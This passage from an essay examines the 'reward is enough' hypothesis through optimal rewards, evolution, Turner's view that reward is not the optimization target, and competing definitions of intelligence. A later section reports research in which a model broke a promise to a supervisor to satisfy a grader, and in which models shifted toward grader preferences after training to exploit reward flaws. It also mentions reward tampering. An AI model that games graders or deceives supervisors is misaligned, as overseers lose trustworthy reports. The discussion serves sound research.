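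The pebble example also depends on an agent that is good at maximizing reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet, and they don't guarantee how much experience learning takes. A weak agent might never find its first pebble. If only one sequence of 20 moves leads to it, and the agent chooses among four directions at random, each attempt has about one chance in a trillion of succeeding. An agent that does find pebbles might keep gathering gravel from a driveway and never discover quarrying.

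One could reply that the Foraging world has only nine squares, and that a rich world offers many more ways to learn. Burda and colleagues' results with curious agents on Atari games give this some support, but the designers of those games may have placed new sights where players need to go.

But a rich world also makes the agent's limits matter more. Silver and colleagues point out that a person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, become a hunter or a farmer, and face locusts or war. They conclude that the knowledge an agent might need far exceeds its capacity. An agent in such a world is therefore always bounded, and bounded agents are the kind that can gain from a well-chosen reward.

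The conflict is therefore real for agents that learn within a lifetime. A rich world may require many abilities whatever the reward, but the reward affects which of them a limited agent acquires first, and whether it acquires them at all. Some rewards also require very little, such as a reward for lying still or for pressing a nearby button. The pebble reward avoids this problem because an agent can always collect more pebbles. Evolution tends to remove animals whose rewards are too easy to earn, but an engineer has to rule out such rewards deliberately.

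A direct test would train copies of the same learner in one rich environment, each with a different reward, then measure how quickly each copy learned tasks that were new to all of them. If the copy rewarded for collecting pebbles did about as well as the others, that would be good evidence that learning ability depends little on the choice of reward.

### Animals that don't pursue fitness

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that animals carry out adaptations that served fitness in the past, rather than pursuing fitness itself. A person with a sweet tooth eats cake because sugar tastes good, and keeps eating it even when it harms their health.

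This objection counts against any version of the hypothesis in which reproductive success is the animal's reward. Silver and colleagues mention that version when they call reproductive success one possible reward signal. However, the optimal reward problem predicts what Tooby and Cosmides describe. An animal that can't work out what leads to descendants does better with a taste for sugar than with a desire for descendants. Silver and colleagues can therefore reply that animals maximize an internal reward that evolution shaped to serve fitness.

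A stronger form of the objection is that some adaptations don't involve reward. A newborn gazelle runs before it has learned anything. In Ackley and Littman's long simulation, approaching plants also became innate, so reward maximization would be a misleading explanation of why the later agents did it.

Silver and colleagues could still include such behaviour by counting it as prior knowledge that a reward-maximizing agent needs. But "maximizing reward" would then no longer describe how the animal produces the behaviour. A biologist could describe almost any successful behaviour as serving some reward, but doing so would be little help in predicting what the animal does when its surroundings change.

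### Whether evolution maximizes anything

The argument that the outer search is also a maximization holds only if evolution maximizes something. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) includes evolution among the things reward maximization fails to explain. Hamidi and Deacon quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms "satisfice", or do well enough, and generally don't optimize.

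One reason is genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. By a standard approximation in population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more offspring has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population, and otherwise disappears. Evolution can therefore lose a better reward function many times before one becomes established.

Another reason is that an organism's success depends on other organisms, which are also evolving. Suppose that mice sharing a field can be restrained or greedy, and that they raise the following average numbers of young:

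| | Among restrained mice | Among greedy mice |
|---|---|---|
| A restrained mouse | 3 | 0.5 |
| A greedy mouse | 4 | 1 |

A greedy mouse does better whichever type of mouse it meets, so greed spreads. Once every mouse is greedy, the average has fallen from 3 to 1. Selection has favoured the more successful type at every stage without maximizing the success of the population. Such a case has no fixed fitness function of the kind Singh and colleagues used, because the score for each reward function depends on the rewards of the other mice.

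Hamidi and Deacon add that organisms establish new niches and alter the ones they occupy. They compare evolution to computer searches that produce variety and require only that each candidate pass a minimum test, such as surviving. They also point to theories in which patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete within one lifetime. If those patterns included reward functions, part of the search for a reward function could happen inside each animal. Hamidi and Deacon present this as a possibility. Neural Darwinism, an earlier research programme with a similar idea, won only limited acceptance.

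These points weaken the claim that evolution is a reward maximizer more than they weaken the optimal reward problem. Singh and colleagues' argument requires only that some reward functions confer an advantage over others, as the reward for food did in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations. Agents in those simulations also ended up with a liking for poison, as one would expect if selection produces adequate reward functions rather than optimal ones. The outer-search argument therefore supports the view that selection tends to improve reward functions in some respects, but not the view that a single quantity, maximized at both levels, explains intelligence.

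### A training signal that may not become a goal

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent that learns from reward may not want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Such a person would choose the brain's reward for eating pizza over eating the pizza.

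Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns how the button works, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because it has never received reward for thinking about the button. If the robot already cares about tidying, it might even avoid the button, since pressing it could change what the robot cares about.

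People often reply that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that want genetic fitness. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In a post about measuring this problem, OpenAI describes an agent that received reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

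Turner limits his claim to policy-gradient methods that use no model of the world. The claim fits the corridor mouse less well, because the mouse estimates future reward and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Planners such as those of Sorg and colleagues calculate expected reward explicitly. Whether reward is an agent's goal therefore depends partly on how the agent chooses its actions.

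The essay *Two notions of a goal* separates target states from success metrics. A target state is a condition an agent tries to bring about, such as having a clean kitchen, while a success metric measures how well things are going. Newborns have only a few target states, such as suckling, and people learn the rest from feedback. Reward could therefore shape what people want without itself being their goal. In a set of 2026 slides, de Font Reaulx describes the resulting puzzle. Reward has to be simple enough to match signals that people are born with, but it is also supposed to be what an agent ultimately tries to achieve. A sweet taste could meet the first requirement but hardly explains why someone values a friendship.

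Language models pose a further problem for Turner's argument, and he wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed them. A language model learns from text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Early in reinforcement learning, it can therefore reason about what will satisfy a grader, and reward can strengthen that reasoning.

There is now evidence that something like this happens. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and Nitishinskaya (2026) changed what models believed about the grader by training copies of a model on synthetic documents that described different grading rules. They then observed whether its behaviour changed to match. They used this method because a model that seeks a grader's approval usually behaves the same as one that does what its developers intended, since the grader normally rewards the intended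 behaviour (Apollo Research's summary of the work, 2026).

Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training. In one test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a task.

| What the documents said the grader rewards | How often the model broke the promise |
|---|---|
| Completing the task | 87% |
| Honesty | 9% |

This reason often appeared explicitly in the model's written reasoning. The tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit flaws in its reward. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference was 33 per cent in the original and 86 per cent in the altered version.

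This is strong evidence against the idea that reward plays no part in what trained language models aim for. It doesn't show that these models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense, which would take reward even without a task. A model could follow the grader because it treats the grader as an authority on what counts as success. The difference between 33 and 86 per cent also supports one of Turner's points, because it shows that training with reward doesn't produce the same degree of reward-seeking in every model.

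*How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) presents evidence that reinforcement learning uses an internal estimate that language models already have of how well or badly they are doing relative to their goals. If so, reward may become linked to a model's existing standards of success instead of creating a new desire for a number. Evidence about internal representations doesn't settle whether a model will act on those standards or on a desire for the number when the two conflict.

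Silver and colleagues' explanation of abilities is still fairly convincing despite this dispute. A robot that came to care about tidiness would still have learned to see and grasp objects because reward strengthened those skills. The definition of intelligence as reward maximization is harder to defend, because a language model can still solve problems after training, when it no longer receives reward. It can be called a reward maximizer only in terms of the reward it received in training or the reward it would receive if training continued. Animals don't raise this difficulty because they keep learning throughout their lives.

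### Three repaired definitions

One could define intelligence as the ability to maximize one's own reward, to do well by an outside objective, or to achieve many assigned goals. The two foragers show how much the choice matters, since the only difference between them was that one received an extra reward for neglected actions.

| Definition of intelligence | Comparison of the two foragers | What the definition gives up |
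|---|---|---|
| Maximizing one's own reward | None, because each pursues a different reward | A common scale, and credit for a well-chosen reward |
| Doing well by an outside objective | The forager with the extra reward is far ahead | Fairness to agents with other aims |
| Achieving many assigned goals | A tie, if the tester's reward replaces the agent's own | Any contribution from the agent's own reward |

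Defining intelligence as maximizing one's own reward is closest to the original hypothesis, and it is useful for comparing two learning algorithms on the same task. But unless the score is adjusted for difficulty, a mouse that receives the same reward whatever it does gets the highest possible score.

Judging intelligence by an outside objective means judging the whole animal, including the reward it inherited. This standard fits the optimal reward problem best, because the search selected the forager's extra reward for improving its performance on such an objective. Reward maximization can still describe the agent from outside. Bowling and colleagues note that a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximize expected reward at least implicitly, whatever signal it received. But the reward in that description comes from the observer's objective, so the agent's internal reward becomes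 one of several means of doing well, alongside memory and planning. Someone also has to choose the objective and justify the choice.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is based on ability across many assigned goals, so it depends less on any single objective. It measures the flexibility that people often mean by intelligence. However, a tester who replaces an agent's reward removes whatever evolution or a designer built into that reward, while a tester who keeps the original reward may end up measuring how much the agent cares about the test.

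In *Reward is Enough*, a set of 2025 lecture slides from McGill University, the lecturer suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. This version is less precise, but it avoids the claim that goals must be a single received number. It would cover Turner's tidy robot, whose goal is a clean room, and an animal whose drives are limits on what its body can tolerate. But it leaves open where the goals come from, so an account of intelligence would still need evolution, a designer or the agent's own learning to supply them.

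Silver and colleagues argue that a set of assigned goals is unnecessary because maximizing a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment would require an agent to achieve a wide variety of subgoals. If they are right, an agent good at maximizing one demanding reward would also do well across many goals, and the two definitions would usually agree. This is most plausible for rewards like the pebble reward, which never runs out and which almost any useful skill helps to increase. The two definitions would still give very different answers for an animal whose reward is easy to satisfy, or a program that can raise its reward by tampering.
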